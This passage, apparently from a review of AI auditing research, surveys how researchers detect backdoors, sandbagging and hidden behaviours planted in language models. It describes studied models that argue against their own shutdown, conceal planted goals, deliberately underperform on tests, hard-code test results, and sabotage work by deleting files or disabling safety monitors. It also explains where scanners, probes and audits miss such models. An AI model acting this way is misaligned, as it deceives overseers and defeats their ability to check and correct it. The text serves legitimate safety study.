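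The perfect score for large language models is misleading. The models in that round were fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, the triggers and responses were random sentences, and the organisers included a backdoored model only if its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators then ran the four best detectors, which had all scored 1.00, on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably. The scores fell by very different amounts, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, the typical detector's score fell by less than 0.05 on weaker backdoors. An attacker who can try many times may still find a weak backdoor useful, such as the punctuation trigger in Hu and colleagues' agents.

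Detectors from one round of image classifiers often did badly on the next round's models. Many could handle a new network design but not a change in the learning rate or the length of training, the same weakness that caused false alarms in the comparison of weights. Examining weights for statistical oddities, which needs no search, worked less well on larger models.

Clean models sometimes had "natural trojans", shortcuts learned by accident, such as treating grass as a sign of a cow. Trigger inversion finds these too, which counts as a false positive. One team reduced such errors by checking whether a recovered trigger contained only features that normally distinguish the two classes. But for a tester who wants to know how a model can fail, a natural trojan is a useful finding, much like the accidental triggers that Murray and colleagues found in commercial chatbots.

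Despite the perfect scores, Reese and colleagues conclude that today's language models make traditional detection methods obsolete, because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. They also note that the programme included very few models with more than seven billion weights. Song, Poovendran and colleagues had begun to study harder cases in an earlier public contest, the Trojan Detection Challenge, which used backdoors designed to escape detection. They report that the entrants greatly improved on strong existing detectors.

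The trading firm Jane Street set a much harder test in February 2026. A participant, zxsimon, reports in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* that the firm planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, and gave entrants all the weights and online access to the models' answers and activations. Another entrant, tushard, relays the results in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. About 15 people found the backdoor in a small warm-up model. Its official trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, though a mention of pi often worked too. Three people worked out the backdoor in the first large model, whose trigger was a starting position in the Game of Life, a mathematical game played on a grid. Nobody fully identified the backdoor in either of the other two large models.

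Unlike most testers, these entrants knew that every model had a backdoor. Recovering the full trigger and behaviour is a stricter goal than deciding that something is wrong, and some entrants may have noticed oddities in the last two models. But a tester who hadn't been told about the backdoor could easily have searched one of those models for weeks and declared it clean.

### What a clean scan certifies

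Microsoft's scanner found 36 of 41 fixed-response backdoors, a sensitivity of 87.8%. If a tester starts with a 10% probability that a model has a backdoor like these, and ignores false alarms, a clean scan lowers it to

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.122}{0.10 \times 0.122 + 0.90} \approx 1.3\%$$

With only 41 models, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 95%, so the answer could be as high as 2.8%. Even that range may be too narrow, because it is calculated as if the models were independent trials, when all of them had the same trigger and response.

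Whether attackers' backdoors resemble the tested ones matters more than the sampling error. Suppose the tester thinks that half of the backdoors an attacker might plant resemble the tested ones, and that the scanner would miss the other half. The sensitivity is then 43.9%, and a clean scan lowers the probability that the model has a backdoor from 10% to 5.9%. If only one in ten resembles them, the probability falls only to 9.2%. No experiment has measured that share, because nobody has a representative sample of the backdoors that real attackers plant. At best, therefore, a clean scan shows that the model has no backdoor of the kinds in the trial, subject to the trial's error rate.

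The wiring assistant would probably pass the scan. It might leak its fine-tuning data, and the scanner might even pick out the sentence about nobody reviewing the replies. But the scanner would then add that sentence before questions about France and square roots, find no increase in similarity, and discard it. To catch the assistant, the firm would need a final test that checked for bad advice about electricity.

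A positive result needs checking too, especially when someone scans a public collection of models. If 10 models in a collection of 10,000 have a backdoor, a scanner with 88% sensitivity finds about nine of them, but with a 1% false alarm rate it also flags about 100 clean ones. Methods that produce a candidate trigger have a large advantage over those that give only a suspicion score, because the tester can try the trigger on both the suspect and the original model and see whether only the suspect changes.

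Running several scans helps if they fail on different models. BAIT looks for a planted response, while Microsoft's scanner looks for a trigger. In three of its five failures on fixed-response backdoors, Microsoft's scanner had still exposed the response, so BAIT might have caught some of those. Neither would help if the trigger has no fixed wording and the behaviour varies with the question. Some developers may prefer to treat every model as suspect and try to remove any backdoor it has. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a treatment after which unknown triggers still worked 4.41% of the time on average, a rate low enough to make any remaining backdoor harder for the next scan to find.

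## Further training as a test of what a model can do or tends to do

The best argument that tests can show a model lacks a behaviour or a piece of knowledge applies when the tester can train the model, as well as question and scan it. Suppose a model fails every question in a chemistry exam. The tester fine-tunes it on ten worked answers and then sets different questions. If it now gets most of them right, it almost certainly knew the chemistry already, because ten answers are too few to teach the subject. If it still fails after thousands of worked answers, while models that know chemistry recover after ten, it probably never knew any.

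Further training can teach a model the ability it is meant to reveal. After training on enough chemistry text, almost any model would pass a chemistry test, and the pass would be no evidence of what it knew beforehand. The tester therefore has to know roughly how much training is enough to bring out an existing ability but too little to teach it.

### How few examples bring out a hidden ability

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, in which case they answered as well as they could. The researchers then fine-tuned these models without using the password, to measure how much of their full performance came back.

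On tasks with long answers, such as writing a program or solving a competition maths problem, one good demonstration was often enough to restore most of the model's performance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, it took a few hundred demonstrations. The team suggests that a single-letter answer gives the model less to learn from than a whole solution and is easier to memorise.

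One demonstration is very unlikely to have taught a model to program. The weaker model, Pythia-1B, provides a rough check, because it was trained on good solutions to a tenth of the problems (about 380 in programming and 1,250 in maths) and remained poor at both.

Fine-tuning also restored abilities that the demonstrations didn't cover. Training on examples from one branch of maths usually restored performance in the others, even when each branch had its own password. But training on examples from a field in which the model had never learned to underperform did little to restore performance in the fields where it had.

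The method failed in three situations that a real tester could easily meet:

- The demonstrations were poor. With solutions from an older Llama model, which were often wrong, the locked models did better than Llama but stayed below their hidden level, however many solutions they saw. Someone testing for an ability that no available expert or model has would be in this position.
- The model couldn't imitate the demonstrations well. Explanations of bugs in code never returned to their hidden quality when the model trained on reference explanations, but did when it trained on explanations in the style it had originally learned.
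- The tester could only reward right answers, without showing any. This often worked for programming. In maths, the locked model imitated Pythia-1B so faithfully that it produced few right answers to reward.

Prompting can sometimes reveal a model's hidden abilities without further training. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) report that prompts alone did this on multiple-choice questions, but that only fine-tuning did on a programming task.

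These results show that fine-tuning can be a sensitive test, though it is probably less sensitive to abilities that nobody has deliberately hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues had just trained their models on the strong answers, which may have made those answers easier to recover. In a toy experiment with very small networks, models that learned to hide an ability from the start of training needed two to four times as many fine-tuning examples as models that learned to hide it afterwards.

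### Measuring how much the training had to supply

One way to rule out that further training taught the model an ability is to train too few parameters to store it. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning that changes only a few randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters.

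Even at 32 bits each, 100 trained numbers hold 400 bytes, about as much as three sentences of text. That is too little to hold a course in arithmetic, so most of the ability the model shows after training must have been there before. The argument gets weaker as training adjusts more numbers, since 10,000 hold as much as a long chapter. Part of the improvement may also come from the model merely learning the expected answer format, which can raise its score a lot.

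In a later paper, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure what a model takes from its training examples, in bits. An answer to which the model gave probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a surprising answer costs more. For $n$ examples with questions $x_i$ and answers $y_i$, the excess description length is

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{i-1}(y_i \mid x_i) \;-\; n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

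Here $p_{i-1}$ is the model's prediction after training on the first $i-1$ examples, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the average loss on a new answer after training.

Suppose two models are trained on 100 yes-or-no questions that all follow one rule. Both start at chance, with a loss of 1 bit per answer, and both end with a loss of 0. The first model already encodes the rule and only has to learn that it applies here. Its loss is 1 bit on the first answer and 0 afterwards, so its EDL is 1 bit. The second model learns the rule gradually, so its loss falls steadily from 1 bit to 0 and its EDL is about 50 bits. A tester who compared only the models' scores before and after training would see no difference between them.

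With a real model, the tester repeats the training on datasets of different sizes and compares the EDL per example. When training elicits an ability, the EDL per example falls from the start, because the model learns most of what it needs from the earliest examples. It rises at first when training teaches a new ability, since each new piece of the skill makes the others more useful. Learning the answer format can distort the early part of the curve, so Donoway and colleagues advise scoring only the answer itself.

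Their best evidence for the distinction comes from an experiment in which they controlled what the models knew. They first taught models to multiply using a different notation, then measured how much information the models needed to learn the target task. That amount fell to between a tenth and a hundredth of its earlier level, and the curve changed from the teaching pattern to the eliciting one. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports the same two patterns across several model families and on tasks ranging from reading comprehension to science questions.

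The measure depends on the training procedure, and Donoway and colleagues developed it only for training on examples, not for training by reward. It is also an average over the test inputs, like a benchmark score, so a behaviour that appears only with a rare trigger would barely change it. The measure therefore suits broad abilities better than triggered behaviour.

### Testing whether unlearned knowledge is gone

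*Unlearning* is training intended to remove something a model has learned, such as facts that would help someone build a biological weapon. Developers who use it are claiming that the model no longer has that knowledge or behaviour, and further training can test the claim.

Doshi and Cooper Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested two well-known unlearning methods. Rewording the questions, or putting five worked examples in the prompt, could raise a model's accuracy on the "unlearned" material more than tenfold. Training on unrelated data restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. Unrelated data can't teach the missing facts, so the models must still have had them.

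Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, turned this idea into a controlled test:

1. Collect facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unconnected events.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on 628 of the facts.
4. Test it on 157 others.

Retraining a model on the year of one event can't reveal the year of another, so any accuracy it recovers on the held-back facts comes from information already in its weights. As a check, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen a set of invented birthdays, trained it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. Its best score was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

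One study tested three unlearning methods on real facts. Some models scored close to chance after unlearning, but after retraining they reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had with the same retraining, so most of the information was still there. The 88% includes lucky guesses. If chance is 25% and the original model scored 70%, a recovery of 88% would be a score of 61.6%, and the model would have regained about 81% of its lead over guessing.

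The results differed for invented birthdays that the model had learned during fine-tuning. With two of the three methods, recovery was below 35%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, guessing would produce roughly the same result, so these methods may have erased them. In a further experiment, Deeb and Roger kept the birthdays in the model but hid them. They stored the birthdays using only the first half of the model's layers, then hid them by training only the second half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. The test can therefore detect hidden birthdays, so erasure is the more likely explanation for the low recovery with the two methods.

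Deeb and Roger warn that a removal method may look more thorough on facts planted by fine-tuning than it would on facts learned in pre-training. This matters for other research because many experiments on hidden knowledge and behaviour use fine-tuning to plant them.

Even if further training fails to recover the facts, they may still be in the model. If each fact were hidden in a different place, training on some of them might not recover the others. This test also doesn't work for skills, since training a model on some programming problems makes it better at the rest.

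### Models that never had the knowledge

Retraining is more informative when the tester can compare the model with one that is known to lack the knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison with small models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the two models' outputs were practically indistinguishable.

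When both models were then trained on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. Seth and Sankarapu had argued that a model hiding a property leaves the same record as one that never had it. That was true of these two models' outputs, but not of how fast they learned Korean.

A third model started from random weights and copied the same English-only outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the model it had copied. Training a network on another's outputs is called *distillation*, and Lee and colleagues used it to make unlearning more thorough. They suppressed the unwanted ability in a model, then distilled that model into a new network. In some cases, the new network learned the ability nearly as slowly as one that had never seen the unwanted data.

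Distilling into a fresh network is expensive, so they also tried partly damaging the old one. They mixed its weights $\theta$ with random noise $N$,

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

and repaired it by distillation. With $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ the network starts afresh. At the strongest setting they used, this matched the resistance of a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation.

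In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents that might contain knowledge relevant to biological weapons from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The stricter of their two filters removed every document with at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, about 8% of the pre-training collection. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models were substantially resistant to long retraining on the subject that had been filtered out.

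| How the developers removed the knowledge or ability | Further training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | 628 related facts, up to six passes | At least 88% of the original accuracy |
| Earlier safeguards against retraining | Several hundred steps or fewer | Safeguards undone |
| Unlearning, then distillation into a fresh network | 500 steps | Much slower relearning than after unlearning alone |
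| Filtered pre-training data | 10,000 steps, 300 million tokens | Substantial resistance |

These trials used different models, subjects and sizes of training step, so the table can't rank the methods exactly. But the gap between a few hundred facts and 300 million tokens is too large for those differences to explain. Unlike someone who receives an unfamiliar model, a developer who filtered the data also has a reason, before running any test, to expect the knowledge to be missing.

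However, O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the dangerous information when it was in the prompt, as it would be if the model had a search tool. None of the defences they tested, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. Filtering therefore supports the claim that a model doesn't know something, but not the claim that it can't help someone who has the right documents.

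### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

Tendencies are harder to test by training than knowledge is. Almost any model can write a reply that leaves out a safety warning, and a few hundred examples will teach it to do so regularly. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, propose making the lesson harder to learn, so that only a model with a head start learns it well. The procedure is as follows:

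1. Write a few hundred examples of the suspected behaviour, with no trigger in the prompts.
2. Fine-tune the model on them, usually for 100 steps, changing only a randomly chosen fraction $p$ of the trainable weights. In the larger models, these are the weights of an adapter.
3. At regular intervals, have a second model score how strongly the answers to new prompts show the behaviour.
4. Do the same with all the trainable weights.
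5. Repeat everything with a control, which is either a similar model that is thought to lack the behaviour or a different behaviour that the same model is thought to lack.

If $e$ is the score and $M_{t,p}$ is the model after $t$ steps with a fraction $p$ of the weights, the *recovered elicitability* is

$$R = \frac{e(M_{t,p})}{e(M_{t,1})}$$

If the score reaches 80 out of 100 when all the weights can change and 40 when only 5% can, $R$ is 0.5. Dividing by the full result adjusts for some behaviours being harder than others to learn completely. A model with the hidden behaviour should have a higher $R$ than the control.

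Kane and colleagues first built five models that behaved badly when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the replies, the same trigger as in the wiring assistant. One ignored obvious dangers, one praised bad reasoning, one left tasks unfinished, one argued against its own shutdown, and one recommended tempting short-term choices. For example, a user who hadn't exercised for 12 years asked which hotel to book for a marathon they had entered the following month. With the trigger, a reply in the style of the danger-ignoring model recommended a hotel near the start and didn't mention the risk of injury. Each of the five models had a control that was trained on similar prompts but always gave good answers.

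The team tried ten prompting attacks on the models with the planted bad behaviour and on their controls. Five attacks supplied the opening words of a bad reply for the model to continue, and five asked it to play a character other than an assistant. Across 100 answers per attack from each model, the bad behaviour appeared at indistinguishable rates in the two groups.

Limited-parameter fine-tuning did distinguish the planted models from their controls. With 5% of the weights trainable, every planted model came to show its behaviour more strongly than its control did. For most behaviours, the difference was largest when 3% to 10% of the weights were trainable. Neither model learned anything when too few weights were trainable, and both learned the behaviour when too many were.

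The team then dropped the control models and trained each planted model on all five behaviours. With 5% of the weights, four of the models each recovered nearly all of their own behaviour, but not of the other four behaviours. The fifth model already left tasks unfinished, but neither it nor the other four learned that behaviour well at 5%.

The next trial used seven models from AuditBench, which another team had trained to have hidden behaviours and not to admit to them. The new training examples showed behaviour related to the hidden behaviour, but not the hidden behaviour itself. For a model that was sceptical of AI legislation, for instance, the examples dismissed internal safety checks and called for the rapid release of powerful models. All seven models learned the related behaviour more readily than Qwen3-14B, the model they came from, and the difference was clearest with 10% to 20%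 of the adapter's weights.

An auditor may therefore not need to guess the behaviour exactly. But Kane and colleagues picked these seven models because their hidden behaviour was clearly visible when compared with the original model, so models with fainter behaviours might give less clear results. Kane and colleagues also leave open how close the examples have to be to the hidden behaviour.

The 27-billion-weight Gemma 3 tends to express distress after several turns of conversation, a behaviour that nobody planted. Other researchers had found two models that don't do this, and these served as controls. With 15% to 25% of the adapter's weights, Gemma expressed nearly as much distress as it did with all of them, while the controls did not. In a comparison of behaviours within Gemma, 5% of the weights was enough to produce distress, but replying in Greek or filling answers with references to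 birds took at least 25%.

The clearest results are for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Another team's automated search had found prompts that led it to claim falsely that it had run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the adapter's weights, $R$ was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for both of the other behaviours.

### What a slow learner is evidence of

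The Qwen result has another possible explanation. Developers train chat models hard against abusing users and recommending drugs, and perhaps less hard against overstating what they have done. The control behaviours might therefore need more weights even if false claims about code were not a hidden tendency. $R$ accounts for how fully a model can learn a behaviour, but not for how many weights the learning takes. This matters because the unfinished-task model, with 5% of its weights, looked as if it lacked a behaviour it had.

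The trials with planted models and their controls largely avoid this problem, since both learn the same behaviour from the same examples. A released model has no matching control. Its developer could compare it with a version from before the suspect training, but an outside tester may have to use other companies' models, which differ in many ways besides the behaviour. In the Qwen trial, the only evidence that the control behaviours were absent was that a search had failed to find them.

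Kane and colleagues say they haven't established the rates of false positives or false negatives. Across the planted models, AuditBench, Gemma and Qwen, they report separation for 14 hidden behaviours. Even if all 14 count as detections, the true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 81%. At that sensitivity, and with no false positives, a test that found nothing would lower the probability of a hidden behaviour from 10% to about 2%. Sensitivity could be lower still, because the team chose the cases and the best fraction of weights varied between them. An auditor who tries seven fractions and reports the widest gap will also sometimes report a gap that arose by chance.

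The method also tests only the behaviours for which somebody writes examples, and the team hasn't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. The method requires access to the weights or a fine-tuning service that lets customers restrict which weights change.

Fine-tuning would still remove one large obstacle for the wiring firm, which wouldn't have to think of the sentence about unreviewed replies. The firm would have to suspect careless advice and write a few hundred examples of it. If the assistant learned to recommend kitchen foil much faster than the model it was built from, the firm would have good reason to hold it back. The fine-tuning wouldn't reveal the trigger, so the firm would then have to find it some other way.

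## Blind audits of models with planted behaviour

Kane and colleagues knew what was hidden in most of their test models and chose their training examples to match. An auditor who receives an unfamiliar model lacks this knowledge. *Auditing games* recreate that situation by having one team train a flaw into a model and another try to identify it without knowing how the first team did it. Because the first team knows the flaw, it can count what the auditors miss as well as what they find.

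### Four teams and one hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known blind audit in 2025. They gave a model the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in *reward models*, the programs that score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 of these flaws, including giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and to answers that end with a film recommendation. They then trained it to exploit the flaws and to conceal that it was doing so. Four human teams investigated the model, and three found the hidden objective.

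Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights and retried two of the original techniques. In the first, the model writes the user's side of a conversation, and in the second, it continues a text about an assistant behaving strangely. Marks and colleagues had found that 1.2% of samples from the first technique and 11.4% from the second revealed something about the reward flaws. With the rebuilt model, almost none did. With an adapter later made by Shenoy and colleagues, the rebuilt model disclosed 16 of its 52 habits, compared with 2 without the adapter, but it never stated that it was trying to please a reward model.

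Three of the four teams succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. All four examined the same model, so their results are weak evidence about other models. Running more games with human auditors is difficult because those who have learned the answer can't play again.

### How AuditBench works

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human auditors with a language model and the single target with 56. They chose 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, show up in most conversations. Others need a particular setting, such as giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 in two ways:

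- *Demonstrations.* The model trained on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- *Documents.* The model trained on 40,000 invented documents about an assistant called PRISM-4 that had the behaviour. During the audit, its instructions told it that it was PRISM-4.

Many of these models revealed their planted behaviour when asked, which would have made the audit too easy. The team therefore collected prompts that drew out confessions and used them to train each model not to confess, with one of two methods. The milder method trained the model to imitate evasive answers. The stricter one, KTO, also penalised confessions. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of suppressing confession produced 56 models.

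The team measured each model's *confession rate* by giving it 50 new prompts and counting the replies in which it explicitly acknowledged its behaviour. Both kinds of training against confession lowered the rate a great deal, and the stricter kind lowered it further. Document-trained models, which had been trained on descriptions of their behaviour, still confessed more readily than demonstration-trained ones, most of which hadn't confessed reliably even before the training against it.

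Each audit then runs as follows:

1. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, chats with the target and may also use one extra tool.
2. After the investigator has written 25,000 tokens, it has to make ten guesses about the planted behaviour.
3. Another model compares the guesses with the truth. The audit succeeds if any of the ten is right.

The team repeated this 16 times for every target and tool, which gives 896 audits per tool.

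### What the investigator found

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Supplying the opening words of a reply, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with the investigator writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
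| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Audits using text completion, in which the target continues raw text instead of replying to a user, succeeded 58.0% of the time on average, but the rate depended heavily on how the target was trained. For document-trained models, the audits succeeded 86.6% of the time with the milder training against confession and 82.6% with the stricter training. Since the four groups of models are the same size, the overall average implies a success rate of about 31% on demonstration-trained models.

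This pattern makes sense, because a model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour may well generate another when asked to continue a text. Microsoft's scanner exploits the same tendency to repeat training data. But a model that learned a bad behaviour from examples or rewards may never have been trained on a description of it, so the figures above 80% are a poor guide to such models. For demonstration-trained models with the stricter training, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

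Having the target write the user's turn worked well on the model that flattered Anthropic's staff, a behaviour that ordinary chat rarely exposed. The target wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then tested how it treated staff from different companies. With the milder training against confession, the method succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of the document-trained version and 14 of 16 of the demonstration-trained one. The second result is surprising, since the demonstrations had not trained the model to write the trigger. Perhaps the replies in the demonstrations often mentioned where the user worked.

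All 56 AuditBench models have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't provide a false alarm rate. Some of the misses may also have occurred because the behaviour wasn't successfully planted. Kane and colleagues checked 13 AuditBench models built on the smaller Qwen3-14B, and only seven met the criteria they had fixed in advance. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to bring it out, and clearly more often than the original Qwen. Sheshadri and colleagues' own checks on the Llama models were more reassuring, as every model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original did.

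### Why white-box tools lagged

Five of the tools operated on the target's activations. They included sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, and *activation oracles*, which are models trained to describe another model's activations in words. On document-trained models with the milder training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on demonstration-trained models with the same milder training. On models with the stricter training, they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

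One likely reason is that most of the tools recorded activations while the target answered 50 general questions, and a behaviour that depends on context may leave little trace in those activations. None of the white-box tools helped with the model that flattered Anthropic's staff. They did better on a document-trained model that was sceptical of AI regulation. Ordinary chat exposed the scepticism in 1 of 16 audits, sparse autoencoders in 8 and activation oracles in 14, but two of the black-box tools exposed it in 15.

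Honesty steering did active harm. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted its time following these up.

Better engineering might change the ranking. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a new honesty tool had success rates of about 83% to 91% on the document-trained models, which are the easier half of the benchmark, compared with 35% to 39% for the original tool. Shenoy and colleagues reached 59% across all 56 models with their adapter, while the best white-box tool in their comparison reached 44%. The figures from Shenoy and colleagues may not match the current benchmark exactly, because Sheshadri and colleagues found a fault in their own KTO training data, retrained the affected models and reran the experiments. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the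 field, still found that tools such as activation oracles gave investigating agents no clear gain.

### Why good evidence did not always lead to a right answer

A tool can produce useful evidence without helping the investigator, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. In two-thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, the investigator never used it. When the investigator could supply the opening words of a reply, it often chose words that the target would have written anyway. The versions with generated prompts did better largely because a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results.

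A tool can also distract the investigator from methods that work. With Petri's summaries, the investigator questioned the target about a third as often as it did without them. It found a habit of giving in to users in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17, but found concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern dramatic kinds of sabotage, and in half of the audits with the summaries, the investigator went on to test ideas taken from them.

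An investigator may see relevant evidence and still not form the right hypothesis. One planted model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model grew more excitable as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

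These mistakes are partly due to the investigator, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might make fewer. They still matter to anyone who cites a tool's accuracy as evidence that a model lacks a behaviour. If a detector finds signs of a behaviour in 90% of the models that have it, but the auditor recognises those signs only half the time, the whole audit has a sensitivity of 45%.

### Looking for models that underperform on purpose

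The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, worked with outside researchers on a game that included harmless models among the targets. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe how a red team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on capability tests (*sandbagging*). A blue team had to identify the sandbagging models. To win, it had to assign each of them at least a 90% probability of sandbagging, assign each harmless model at most 50%, and present evidence that a referee could follow.

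The blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes. It then had another 80, in which it could also fine-tune the models.

| Model | Underperforming on purpose? | Blue team's probability before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

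Before fine-tuning the models, the blue team was right only about Oak, and it wrongly declared Cedar the one model fit to release. With fine-tuning, it got Cedar and Maple right but switched to the wrong answer on Oak, so it was right about two of the five models. The rules probably encouraged the team to exaggerate its confidence, but that doesn't explain why it suspected the wrong models.

Reading transcripts failed because Cedar's mistakes looked like those of an honest, weaker model, as Mahran's theory would predict. The method also raised false alarms about harmless models. An automated reader flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% as suspicious because it was so close to one half. Yew was a copy of the blue team's small trusted reference model, with extra layers that did nothing. The team mistook Yew for a larger model and found its ordinary failures suspicious.

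Prompting was no better. The team tried 16 sets of instructions, including Bible verses, and looked for unexpected jumps in performance. Harmless models often improved as much as the underperforming ones, and Cedar improved less than Yew. The team found no principled way to tell which improvements were suspicious.

Probes for deception gave high readings for Cedar on many tests and would have improved the team's verdict, but the team didn't trust them enough. The probes had also reacted to Baobab's habit of using double negatives. The red team had trained in this habit because it expected probes to react to it. On Oak, the probes didn't work at all. The team discovered this itself when it instructed Oak to underperform and the readings didn't rise.

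Fine-tuning on a single worked solution was the best method in the game. It restored Cedar's full performance on the tasks where Cedar had underperformed. The blue team ran out of time to try it on the task where Oak underperformed, but in a later trial it raised Oak's score there by about 35 percentage points. That gain should have been enough to reveal the underperformance, though it overstated the true gap, which was only about 13 points.

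The method has two weaknesses as a detector. First, it also raised the scores of honest models, by 10 points for Baobab on a science test and by 10 points for the trusted reference model on a reasoning test, because ordinary tests hadn't brought out everything those models could do. Second, it needs an example of the right task. Training Cedar on most tasks improved it on others, but training Oak on one task did almost nothing for the task on which it underperformed. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests, which had worked in some earlier studies, improved none of them.

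After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried adding random noise to the models' weights, which can disrupt whatever is suppressing performance. The best score with noise was on average 9.4% above normal on tasks where a model was underperforming and 3.8% above normal on other tasks. The ranges overlapped too much to show which models were underperforming. Sparse autoencoders revealed some suspicious features in both underperforming models. But the most active feature in the original Llama during the tests concerned refusing unethical requests, and it could easily have caused a false alarm.

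Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing deliberate underperformance may be easier than detecting it. They advise developers to train a model on correct examples of a dangerous-capability test before relying on its score. Training may also raise the score of a model that wasn't underperforming deliberately, but this is acceptable because the developer wants the highest score the model can reach. The method doesn't help with open-ended tasks for which nobody can write a correct example, and a future model might perform well in training and still underperform deliberately elsewhere. Taylor and colleagues also recommend more work on probes as a second safeguard.

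The study gives no detection rate because it had only ten models and one blue team. Five of the models came from an earlier practice game, in which the red team made little effort to mislead the blue team. In that game, the blue team caught one of two underperforming models, became moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms. How hard the red team tries may therefore affect the result as much as the choice of method.

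### An audit that caught every saboteur

Anthropic's researchers got a much better result when the models did not hide their planted behaviour. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting files or disabling a safety monitor they had been asked to repair. Two harmless versions served as controls. A shortened form of the company's usual audit produced about 2,100 test conversations per model, and a human auditor had two hours to examine the results.

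The auditor classified all five models correctly, assigning a probability of sabotage above 97% to each of the three saboteurs and below 50% to both harmless models. Random coin flips would classify all five correctly about 3% of the time. But with only three saboteurs, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 37%.

On its own, the automated auditor exposed only one of the three models. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, and its notes on individual conversations were nearly always right, but its averages and overall summary did not show this evidence. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores for worrying or bizarre behaviour. An automated audit summary that shows no problems is therefore weaker evidence than the conversations it summarises.

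Treutlein and colleagues limit their conclusion to overt sabotage. They suggest repeating the test with models that sabotage more subtly, that hide their intentions, or that recognise when somebody is testing them.

### How much one failed audit should lower suspicion

AuditBench's success rates can serve as the sensitivity in the formula for a clean result. Suppose that a tester starts with a 10% probability that a model has a hidden behaviour, uses text completion with generated prompts, and finds nothing. If the behaviour is like those in AuditBench, and ignoring false alarms, the probability falls to

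$$\frac{0.10 \times (1-0.58)}{0.10 \times (1-0.58) + 0.90} \approx 4.5\%$$

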